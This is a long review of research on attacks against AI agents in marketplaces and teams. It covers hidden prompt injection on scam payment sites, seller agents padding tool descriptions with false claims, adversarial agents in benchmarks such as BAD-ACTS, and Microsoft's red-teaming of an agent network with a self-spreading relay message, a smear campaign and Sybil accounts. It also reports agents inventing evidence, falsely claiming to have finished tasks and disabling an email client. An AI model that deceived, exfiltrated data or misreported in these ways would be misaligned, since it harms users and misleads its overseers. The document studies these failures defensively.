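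The payments show how much trade the manipulator diverted, but not how much the customers lost, which depends on whether the manipulator could supply what they wanted. The descriptions were also fixed in advance. The attacker in the ultimatum game searched for wording that would work on its victims, but nobody did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its resistance to five texts is only modestly reassuring.

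All of the tested models now have successors, and later tests have had mixed results. Of the models in SocialReasoning-Bench, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused manipulative counterparts with any regularity. *AgentLAB* (2026) spread the persuasion over several steps of a shopping task. In one example, an agent looking for a cheap shirt read biased claims in the search results and on the product pages, then bought a shirt for $49.99 although it had seen one for $13.71. Without the planted claims, agents in these tests chose nearly the cheapest option.

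### Winning by answering first

Bansal and colleagues found another weakness that a seller can exploit without lying. They varied the order in which three businesses' proposals reached the customer's agent and recorded which one it accepted. Microsoft's summary gives these rates:

| Customer's model | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
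| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

GPT-4.1 showed the least bias toward the first offer. When shopping for contractors, it took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every false claim and planted instruction but nearly always took the first offer, so a test for one weakness can miss the other. To exploit the bias toward first offers, a business needs only a program that immediately answers every enquiry with a high but acceptable price.

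All of these rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from about 15 purchases. The differences between models may therefore be chance, although the overall preference for the first offer is too strong to be chance. Accepting the first offer is harmless if the later ones are no better, but an agent that pays immediately never finds out whether they are better.

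Another of the study's experiments suggests that the habit can harm customers. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' welfare fell by 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 4 percent with GPT-4o, although having more choice should have helped them. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, and its customers were still worse off. The researchers suspect that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor offers early and accepted them. Long lists may also have confused the models.

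Newer models have done better at comparing options they see together. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between hotels in New York. Five small or older open models took the first-listed hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time, so anyone who controlled the order of the list could largely determine which hotel they booked. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. But every hotel was on the page from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would wait for a second offer.

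Newer models may still close deals too quickly. In *PrefBench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus acted as sellers, and each settled in the first round in at least 7,408 of 7,500 negotiations, although their instructions told them not to aim only for immediate acceptance. They earned far less than a simple program that lowered its price gradually. Because the models were selling, these results are only indirect evidence of how they would behave as buyers.

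A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying quickly by holding sellers' proposals and delivering them together. Their order might then affect the shopping agent's choice instead.

### Descriptions tuned to the buyer

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges, and recorded almost 4,000 choices by each of three models. All three favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product about 4.5 percent of the time if it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. The effect remained when the researchers told the models to ignore position, and when they replaced the web page with a plain text list.

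Bansal and colleagues had found almost no effect of list position with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the same models. They recorded far fewer purchases, so they could easily have missed an effect. Their agents could also question the sellers before choosing, which may explain the different result.

For a product that a model would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge also raised the rate to 24 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. In the restaurant market, false awards in a seller's own description had little effect on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models may give more weight to the platform's labels than to the seller's claims. If so, a seller could gain more by obtaining a badge dishonestly than by claiming false awards.

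Allouah and colleagues then tested an AI agent working for a seller. They ran 200 shopping trials to measure each product's market share, and picked one product to promote. The seller agent saw the page, the product's features and every competitor's share. It rewrote only the product's description, and had been told not to invent features. The researchers repeated the same 200 trials with the new description, so any change in market share came from the rewriting.

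| Shopping model | Average change in market share | Largest gains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points | Toilet paper +15.4, phone cover +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points | Mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points | Phone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

The effect was uneven, which the averages don't show. Across eight product categories and three models, the new description made a significant difference in only six of the 24 combinations. Those six are the gains listed in the table. A seller could run the same trials privately and keep only the descriptions that work.

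Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. The seller agent was told not to invent anything, and a clearer description can help a customer. But the products did not change, so a rewrite that moved a fifth of all purchases must have either conveyed something the original description conveyed badly or appealed to a quirk of the model. The experiment did not measure which product was best for the customer, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The advantage may also be short-lived. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products.

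### When every seller has an agent

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) added the missing measure of what each product can do and let all the sellers adapt at once. The sellers offer real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on 30 Amazon products or Instagram accounts and recorded which of 12 kinds of information it returned, such as price or rating. They therefore knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions a buyer might ask.

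Each tool had a seller agent that saw an example of the tool's real output, all the current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The seller was told to get its tool chosen more often in the next round, with no instructions about honesty or exaggeration. The buyers were two current coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only the descriptions, in random order, and chose one tool per question.

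The researchers ran the market five times, each with a different model as the sellers. In every run, the descriptions listed more kinds of information over time, including some that the tool failed to return for most products or accounts. With four of the models, the final descriptions contained an average of at most 0.8 claims that contradicted the example output, and buyers answered about as many questions as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average was 4.7 such claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram.

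| Market | Buyers' success with original descriptions | After Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote them | Random choice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 89% | About 30% | 28% | 98% |
| Instagram | 77% | 40% | 35% | 94% |

The Gemini sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools until the ten descriptions were hard to tell apart. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list, and tools that could answer almost nothing got between a quarter and two-fifths of the choices. A better buyer model would not have helped much, because when every seller makes the same claims, the descriptions don't contain the information a buyer needs. In the restaurant market, by contrast, the honest information was available and some models used it.

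Nobody had instructed these sellers to mislead anyone, so they are not adversarial agents in the usual sense. Like Byrd's trading agent, they found that a harmful tactic served an ordinary goal. That is why the difference between the five models matters. Tang and colleagues argue that developers should test a model's honesty as a seller before deploying it as one, since most honesty tests measure only how a model treats the person it is talking to.

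The market was unusually favourable to false claims. Buyers saw no vendor names, ratings or usage figures, and they could not remember which tools had failed because each question started a new session. A real coding agent could try another tool if the first returned nothing useful, which would reduce the damage, although the user would still pay for the wasted attempts.

### Payment traps on the open web

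Some people outside the laboratory are already trying to get money from agents. In mid-2026, the security company Zscaler reported a group of websites that combine false claims with prompt injection. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examines in detail one site that poses as documentation for a software library. The site's operators filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming problem might find it. Text hidden from human visitors presents a licence fee of about $3 as a routine step in fixing the problem. The visible page also asks human developers to pay. Zscaler traced ten such sites to one GitHub account.

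Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, told it to work independently, and tested it on the site with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The agent ran in a sandbox, so no real money moved. It had no spending limit, but a limit might not have made much difference. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspects the operators ask for small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay under agents' usual spending limits.

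It is unclear whether the sites have ever taken money from an agent. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the campaigns caused financial losses, but this claim appears in an AI-generated summary that cites nothing beyond Zscaler's work. Zscaler found that the operators' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the amounts the site requests, so they may have come from earlier scams. The site also accepts card payments, which would not appear in the wallet.

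These sites are static pages, not agents. Zscaler's test shows that a static page can get some models to pay, but it doesn't show how the other 22 would respond to a seller that adapts. The result also doesn't mean that four in 26 agents in use would pay, because the test gave every model equal weight and used only one agent design.

The design of the agent can matter as much as the model. In a test by the security company Guardio, the AI browser Comet sometimes bought an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart site. When journalists tried ordinary purchases for the iTnews article *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*, Comet filled the cart but would not enter payment details or check out. An agent that always leaves payment to its user can still choose a bad seller, but the user has a chance to notice before paying.

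Zscaler also tested a site that impersonates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructs AI systems to treat it as the official one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake site legitimate when it was the only source provided. GPT-5.4 made the same mistake when the fake site appeared among other web sources that did not include the real one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site.

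## One malicious agent inside a team

A shopping agent has an obvious reason to doubt a seller, who profits from the sale. But agents in a team work towards the same goal and rely on one another's reports, because checking everything would undo the benefit of dividing the work. A hostile member is therefore trusted from the start. It can also make use of powers it doesn't have, for example by persuading the teammate that controls the bank account to make a payment.

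### Steering teammates into a joint failure

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents train together for one shared reward. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker that takes over one member of a trained team while the others' policies stay fixed. The attacker cannot choose which member to control and does not know the other members' weights or rewards. It sees the whole game during its training, but only its own observations afterwards. The method is named after minority influence, the social psychology term for a small group swaying a larger one.

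An adversary trained only to lower the team's score gets no credit for influence as such, so Li and colleagues add a reward for it. Researchers often measure influence between cooperating agents by mutual information:

I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a)

Here *a* is the adversary's action, *b* is a teammate's next action, and H measures uncertainty, given the current state and what the teammates are doing now. The measure is high if knowing *a* makes *b* much easier to predict. But an adversary can achieve that by fitting in with what its teammates were about to do anyway, which changes nothing. Li and colleagues therefore drop H(b | a). The remaining term would only reward making teammates unpredictable, so they replace it with a measure of how close each teammate comes to a harmful target. The adversary then maximises

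r + λ · Σ_i closeness(predicted action of teammate *i*, target action for teammate *i*)

where r is the ordinary reward for hurting the team and λ sets the weight given to influence. One network predicts the teammates' actions. A separate learning agent picks the targets, and learns by trial and error which combinations hurt the team most over the whole game. The adversary needs neither of them once it has finished training.

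The method beat four earlier attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, half of them StarCraft II battles and half involving robots whose joints are controlled by different agents. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the adversary drew some teammates off course, so the team met the enemy in two groups, one after the other. The teammates also scattered their fire instead of concentrating on one enemy at a time.

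Li and colleagues then tried the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the adversary drove away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new one, one robot left the group to join the adversary. This is a modest success, although Li and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind on real robots. In all of these tasks, the team also loses the honest work of one member, so its total loss overstates the effect of the manipulation. The comparison with earlier attacks avoids this problem because the team lost a member's work in those too.

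### Making each member the adversary in turn

Language-model teams usually divide work by role, and only some roles can use a given tool. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, introduced BAD-ACTS, a benchmark with five simulated teams:

- a travel planning service, where any agent can message any other
- a personal assistant, where a central planner delegates to specialists
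- a financial newsroom with a chief editor and several layers below
- a software company where every agent talks only to the chief executive
- a debate, where copies of one model speak in a fixed order

The benchmark is built around a list of 238 harmful actions, such as sending a particular message or deleting a file. For each action, the researchers made every agent the adversary in turn, telling it to keep doing its normal job while getting a teammate to carry out the action. They left out cases where the adversary could have carried out the action alone. A run ended when the team's leader closed it or after 50 turns.

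Simple rules then checked the team's tool calls for the target action. In 100 sampled runs, the rules agreed with human raters 98 percent of the time. A language-model judge agreed 80 percent of the time, and it often marked successful attacks as failures because their details differed slightly from the target. The main results count an attack as successful if it worked from at least one position in the team, so they describe a well-placed adversary rather than a typical one. The table gives success rates for four of the eight models and the average for all eight.

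| Harm | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Nemo | Qwen3 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 82% | 76% | 59% | 40% | 63% |
| Unwanted advertising | 100% | 93% | 50% | 60% | 79% |
| Refusing to do the user's task | 96% | 96% | 85% | 26% | 76% |
| Misinformation | 87% | 84% | 51% | 48% | 69% |
| Unauthorised purchases | 87% | 71% | 29% | 78% | 65% |
| Offensive content | 72% | 75% | 55% | 37% | 61% |
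| Copyright infringement | 96% | 71% | 38% | 17% | 59% |
| Deleting files | 76% | 71% | 48% | 38% | 56% |

Nöther and colleagues argue that safety training protects better against harmful text than against harms that only an agent with tools can cause. The advertising result fits that claim, but attempts to delete files succeeded less often than attempts to produce offensive content.

In the experiments, more capable models were also more vulnerable. The attack success rate rose from 68 percent for the small version of Llama to 82 percent for the large one. But the adversary always ran on the same model as its victims, so a stronger model may have been easier to manipulate, better at manipulating, or more competent at carrying out the harmful action. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, had the lowest overall rate. It gave way in only 13 percent of debate attacks but in 95 percent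 of those on the travel service, so its reasoning protected it much better in arguments than in routine requests from colleagues.

Adversarial agents did more damage than instructions planted in the user's request, succeeding 82 percent of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 64 percent for the planted instructions. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the 82 percent is based on the best of several positions for the adversary.

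As a defence, Nöther and colleagues added a guardian agent that reads the messages between team members and ends the job if it detects an adversary. Attack success fell by 63 percent with Mistral Nemo, 55 percent with Llama 3.1 70B, 30 percent with Command-R and 27 percent with GPT-4.1. If the GPT-4.1 reduction applies to the rate in the table, more than half of the attacks on GPT-4.1 teams would still succeed.

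The guardian had no significant effect on the quality of the teams' plans when there was no adversary. Across 500 such jobs per environment, a language-model judge rated the plans 3.67 out of 5 with a guardian and 3.56 without one. But the user loses the whole job whenever the guardian steps in, so an adversary meant only to stop the team from working could succeed by getting caught.

### Members that sabotage, collude or contradict

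*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in teams of four, working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Three of the benchmark's six attacks use hostile members. A Byzantine agent, named after a classic problem about traitorous generals, gives wrong or nonsensical output. Colluding agents work together towards a harmful goal. Contradicting agents have similar jobs and deliberately give conflicting information, so that the team fails to finish its task or does something harmful.

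The researchers ran the same tasks in three structures. In one, an orchestrator makes the plan and assigns each step. In another, agents take turns in a fixed order. In the third, called a swarm, each agent chooses who goes next. Averaged over the ten models, the published results work out as follows:

| Structure | Byzantine agent succeeds | Colluding agents succeed | Contradicting agents succeed | Harmless tasks completed without attack |
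|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 44% | 4% | 10% | 46% |
| Fixed order | 47% | 13% | 23% | 49% |
| Swarm | 47% | 3% | 14% | 39% |

A Byzantine agent can ruin the result with its own bad output, without persuading anyone. Its high success rate mostly shows that teammates fail to catch bad work. Collusion rates were low partly because several attacks in which one colluder succeeded and the other failed did not count as successes. Individual models' collusion rates ranged from 0 to 34 percent, although the paper's text gives a range of 2 to 16 percent.

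Kavathekar and colleagues report that teams built with CrewAI, another software framework, were safer on average across all six attacks. They credit its practice of assigning tasks before work begins. But for teams with an orchestrator, the advantage comes entirely from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused far more requests in CrewAI. The other six models tested in both frameworks average about 30 out of 100 for safety in CrewAI and 31 in the original framework. For teams that work in a fixed order, CrewAI still leads 27 to 21.

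### Hierarchy, chain and open discussion

An orchestrator therefore seems to help against members that contradict each other, but Kavathekar and colleagues warn that it is also a single point of failure. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared team structures more directly by making one agent in each of six existing systems produce subtle errors. Performance fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchies, 10.5 percent in flat teams where everyone talks to everyone, and 23.7 percent in chains where each agent passes its work to the next.

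Their explanation is that the agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several answers to the same problem and can reject a bad one. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no teammate produced an alternative. The benefit may therefore come more from having a second answer than from having an agent in charge. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. Errors did by far the most damage in programming, which was the only task for one of the two chains and one of the two flat teams, while both hierarchies also did mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

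BAD-ACTS suggests the opposite, since its hierarchical newsroom was less safe than its personal assistant or debate for most models. But each structure it tested had a different job. The assistant and the software company are both centralised, and Mistral Nemo's rate was 54 percent in one and 81 percent in the other, so the job matters at least as much as the structure.

Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. One adds an instruction to every agent's role that lets it challenge messages from others. The other adds an inspector that reviews and corrects messages. Together they worked best in the two most vulnerable systems, and recovered up to 96.4 percent of the lost performance. The inspector uses computation even when every agent is honest, because it still has to read the team's messages. The errors in these tests also came without supporting arguments, so an agent that defends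 its mistakes might be harder to correct.

### Winning a group debate

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. This is meant to let a model with the right answer correct the others, but a model that lies confidently can also mislead them. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues gave one of three debaters a wrong answer and told it to convince the other two. The table shows the change in majority-vote accuracy, in percentage points, from the first to the last of three rounds.

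| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medical exams | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

The adversary's wrong vote already counts in the first round, so these changes come from the discussion. GPT-4o mostly resisted persuasion, and its agreement with the adversary fell on all four tests. When the adversary generated several arguments and used the one a separate model rated most convincing, GPT-4o's small gain on the test of common misconceptions became a loss of 5 points.

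Longer debates did not help. Even over nine rounds, honest models that had adopted the wrong answer did not return to the right one. Larger groups were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy from round to round as smaller ones. By contrast, *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams become more resilient to random breakdowns as they gain members and connections.

Warning the honest debaters about a possible adversary helped with most models but not all. A warning could also make the debaters reject honest corrections, which are the reason for holding a debate. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader worked with a misleading adviser, and the leader's instructions, the order of the agents and even their names strongly influenced the outcome.

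An agent can mislead a debate without being hostile. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* had three models discuss photographs of plants. Grok 4.20, one of the less accurate models, changed its own verdict in only 1.3 percent of cases but led another model to change its verdict 324 times.

### Adding an honest outsider

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one agent can change the accuracy of the others in a debate. Three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debated difficult mathematics problems for five rounds and answered 42 percent correctly. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced one of them, the two remaining Llama agents answered 71 percent correctly. When GPT-OSS-120B had instructions to defend a plausible wrong answer, their accuracy fell to 22 percent.

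The newcomer made the Llama agents change their minds about equally often whether it was honest or hostile. In the first round of revision, 35 percent of their changes ended in a wrong answer when the newcomer was honest and 90 percent when it was hostile. GPT-4.1 agents showed the same pattern more weakly, at 59 and 76 percent.

An honest outsider can also protect a team that already contains an adversary. Nilayam and colleagues took the problems that every honest agent had initially solved and counted how often at least one of them had switched to a wrong answer by the end:

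| Honest agents and subject | No adversary | One adversary | One adversary, one honest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The last column counts the outsider as one of the honest agents, so if the outsider rarely abandons a correct answer, the rate falls even if its teammate is no harder to persuade.

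This defence improves honest work instead of slowing it, but the outsider might be the adversary. Nilayam and colleagues calculate that adding an outsider to the Llama team reduces harmful changes of mind on average unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds about 98 percent. The threshold for final accuracy is lower, about 59 percent, because an honest outsider raises accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20.

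Malicious agents do much less damage when the honest agents can check the answer themselves. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven language-model agents kept their consensus on school-level arithmetic in most network layouts with as many as six malicious members, whereas conventional agents could tolerate only two or three. Very small models lack this advantage. Nilayam and colleagues found that when models with about a billion parameters changed their answers on the same arithmetic test, the new answer was wrong 84 percent of the time, even when no agent was lying.

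### A partner from another organisation

Some agents delegate work to agents that other companies run. In late 2025, security researchers at Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 showed how a remote agent can abuse a multi-turn conversation. A financial assistant asked a remote research agent for market news, and the remote agent built trust through further exchanges before delivering it. In one test the assistant revealed its user's earlier conversation, and in another it bought ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary user would have seen only the final answer.

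The attack relied on the assistant's willingness to trust a collaborator, not on a flaw in Agent2Agent, the protocol that connected the two. The same attack could happen over any protocol that lets agents remember what they have said to each other. Unit 42 had not seen real attackers use it, and two demonstrations don't show how often it would work.

Unit 42, whose company sells protection against such attacks, considers human approval the best defence, as long as the request reaches the user through a channel the model cannot influence. Requiring approval would have exposed the share purchase, but it would also have interrupted the user for every legitimate trade. It would have done less to prevent the conversation from leaking, because the assistant revealed it in ordinary replies that few users would want to approve one by one.

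## A network of more than 100 agents under attack

The remote agent in Unit 42's demonstrations manipulated one assistant in a private conversation. On a platform where any agent can message any other, a manipulated agent can then manipulate others. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes four such attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents had been talking to one another for weeks.

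Each agent worked for a human principal and ran continuously on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. A timer activated it every few minutes, so it could act without anyone asking. The agents posted on a shared forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, paid one another and traded goods. They also voted on posts, and an agent whose score fell too low lost access to some tools. The platform made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and limited their tool use.

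### A message that spreads itself

In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a single message, worded as a relay game, with instructions to look up its principal's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group complied, and each chose the next recipient itself. The message returned to the first agent after six hops and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The wait between posts didn't stop it, presumably because it travelled by direct message.

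By then the message had triggered more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals had to pay for. An attacker who didn't want the wallet data could use the same trick to run up other people's bills and exhaust the tool budgets their agents need for real work.

A conventional computer worm copies itself by exploiting a flaw in software. This one needed only agents that do what a peer asks. Suppose each agent complies with probability *p*, and each one that complies forwards the message to *k* others. The average number of new victims per victim is then

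R = k · p

In the relay game *k* is 1, so the first refusal ends the chain. If *p* were 90 percent, the message would get through six agents about half the time, and if *p* were 50 percent, less than 2 percent of the time. So the six agents were probably quite compliant, although one chain is very little evidence. A message that told each agent to contact ten others could spread with a much lower *p*. At 20 percent, a developer who tested the model alone would see it refuse four times out of five, but each victim would still produce two more on average, and the number of new victims would double at each step until there were no fresh agents left to reach.

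Researchers had studied self-spreading prompts before. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025) planted a malicious prompt in one agent's input, and the prompt could then spread to other agents through messages. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the assistants never communicate directly, and the attack spreads through files that their users share. Each of its three large simulations has 30 people, who belong to overlapping circles such as a book club or a group of former coworkers and give their assistants about 190 tasks in total.

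In those simulations, the designers control who shares what with whom, so they can study spread much more carefully than they could on a live platform. Between 65 and 80 percent of the agents are within three hops of a starting point, and the attack can reach each agent through two to six separate files. The designers chose these numbers so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach every agent. The infection rates are therefore not a forecast for a real office.

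An attacker may not need to write the message either. *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* describes an experiment called *Mind Viruses*, in which Papadopoulos and co-workers used an evolutionary algorithm to produce instructions that persist and spread. The algorithm selects for spread much as the attacker in the ultimatum game selected for profit. One test used a chain of agents that interacted briefly and then lost their context, the text a model is working from. An instruction can survive this loss if an agent has saved it in a file that later sessions read, such as a memory log or shared notes.

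### A smear carried by other agents

In the second attack, the attacker set out to ruin one agent's reputation without posting anything itself. It persuaded another agent to post on the forum that the target was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to upvote the post and add invented support. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, with 108 of the comments written by the agent that started it. Other agents made up evidence, such as a claim that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

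Votes made the accusation more visible, which brought in more comments, and the next agent to read those comments could take them as evidence. The downvotes could also have limited what the target was able to do, because a low score restricts an agent's tools. That gives other agents a reason not to defend the target, if they consider their own scores. The person whose agent made the accusation had not written or approved it, and nothing on the forum pointed to the attacker.

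The number of comments is hard to interpret because agents that run every few minutes might comment endlessly on any popular thread, and Microsoft Research gives no figures for a harmless post. The 42 agents also include those the attacker had nudged. The invented evidence is more worrying, at least where it came from agents the attacker had never contacted.

### Three accounts that vouch for one another

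In the third attack, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names, using only the standard sign-up. Each account wrote to the victim about the same fictitious audit, in different words and at slightly different times. Each also named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it, so any attempt to check the story with them led back to the attacker.

This works on a careful agent because the agent treats the accounts as independent. Suppose it starts out thinking that there is a 10 percent chance that the audit is real, and that a message like this is three times as likely to arrive if the audit is real than if it isn't. One message raises the chance to 25 percent. Three independent messages multiply the odds by 27, which raises the chance to 75 percent. But if one party controls all three accounts, the second and third messages add almost nothing, and the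 chance should stay at about 25 percent.

Many agents complied. One received messages from all three accounts within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging, a summary of each conversation, timestamps and message counts. Another ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before anything else. This is potentially worse than a leak because the text can influence everything the agent does afterwards. A third agent claimed that it had already completed the verification, but the system logs contained no record of it.

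Some agents refused. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", and another called the approach "social engineering by consensus". The timing could also have revealed the attack, since three unconnected auditors would rarely write within eight seconds of each other.

It is unclear how much the false consensus contributed, and one official-sounding name might have been enough to persuade some victims. The researchers don't report what happened when a single account made the same request, and the agents in the relay game had given up wallet data without any corroboration.

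### A request passed through an intermediary

In the fourth attack, a principal had given an agent sensitive personal details, including a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker sent one message to a second agent, telling it that it was the first agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the first agent's setup and report back. The attacker never contacted the first agent.

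The intermediary rewrote the message instead of forwarding it, adding a friendly introduction and expanding the brief instruction into a questionnaire about what the target's user needed and what was causing difficulty. Over five messages, the target disclosed all four kinds of information, and the intermediary passed them to the attacker.

This rewriting makes the attack hard to trace. A filter that looks for copies of a known malicious message would find none, because the target received new text from an agent with no hostile purpose. In other tests on the platform, agents sent the attacker summaries of private messages, in one case within seconds. Some also forwarded fake security alerts to their own principals, so the attacker reached people it could not contact directly.

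Microsoft Research doesn't compare this with a direct request from the attacker, which the target might also have answered. In that case the intermediary only concealed who was asking, though that would still be useful to an attacker who expects an investigation.

### What a test of one agent would miss

Microsoft Research says that none of these attacks can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. This claim is slightly too strong, because a developer could observe some of the failures by playing the other agents' parts.

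| Attack | What a test of one agent could show | What only the network shows |
|---|---|---|
| Relay message | The agent gives a stranger private data and forwards the request | The message returns to earlier victims and runs up their bills |
| Smear | The agent repeats an accusation without evidence | Each repetition makes the accusation look better supported |
| Sybil accounts | The agent trusts three matching messages | One party controls all three senders |
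| Intermediary | One agent writes a helpful questionnaire, and another answers it | The answers go to someone else |

The intermediary is the hardest of the three agents to judge on its own. Its task was to welcome a new colleague, and a tester who saw only its messages might rate it well. Recognizing the attack requires following the information from the target through the intermediary to the attacker, which none of the agents' principals could do.

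The smear is hard to reproduce in a single-agent test for a different reason. An agent's reply depends on the comments already in the thread. A tester could write those comments, but would have to guess how far other agents would take the accusation, which drew 299 comments on the live platform.

### Warnings and a manifesto

A few agents began to resist without specific instructions. One regularly posted warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. After the attacks set off a discussion on the forum, another agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became one of the top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents adopted the same norms before facing any attack.

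The repeated wording is good evidence that the manifesto influenced what agents wrote. It is less certain that the manifesto caused the refusals, because no comparison group faced the same attacks without having seen it. The researchers also give no success rates from before and after the manifesto. Agents with weeks of history may have recognised an attack they had already met, although this would not explain why new agents were also cautious.

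The manifesto and the smear both spread when one agent posted a warning, other agents voted it up, and more agents then repeated it. The smear was a false security warning, and agents that have learned to take warnings seriously could be easier to turn against an innocent target. The agent that objected to the witch hunt was right, but the forum voted it down, so votes are a poor guide to which warnings deserve attention.

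The agents' weakness may be partly due to the models they ran on. Shopping agents running GPT-4o had been among the easiest to mislead, while those running GPT-4.1 had mostly resisted. Microsoft Research doesn't break down its results by model, so a few older models could have caused many of the failures.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

A smaller experiment from February 2026 gave outsiders far more freedom to attack. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord. The other two used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Each agent had its own virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access, and could set up an email account. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents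 and trying to break them.

The study presents eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, revealed sensitive information, were fooled by false identities and passed unsafe practices to one another. They also spread defamatory claims, as the agents on Microsoft's forum did. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Because one agent had no tool for deleting a single email, it disabled its entire email client to protect a secret, and it never properly checked that the secret was gone.

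Shapira and colleagues also describe five failed attacks, including one in which the agents coordinated with one another over suspicious requests. As on Microsoft's platform, contact between agents could help them resist attacks.

Each agent could rewrite its own memory and operating instructions, and OpenClaw reloaded the instructions on every turn. An outsider who persuaded an agent to change them could influence it long after the conversation ended. The victim that pasted the false auditors' text into its system prompt had the same weakness.

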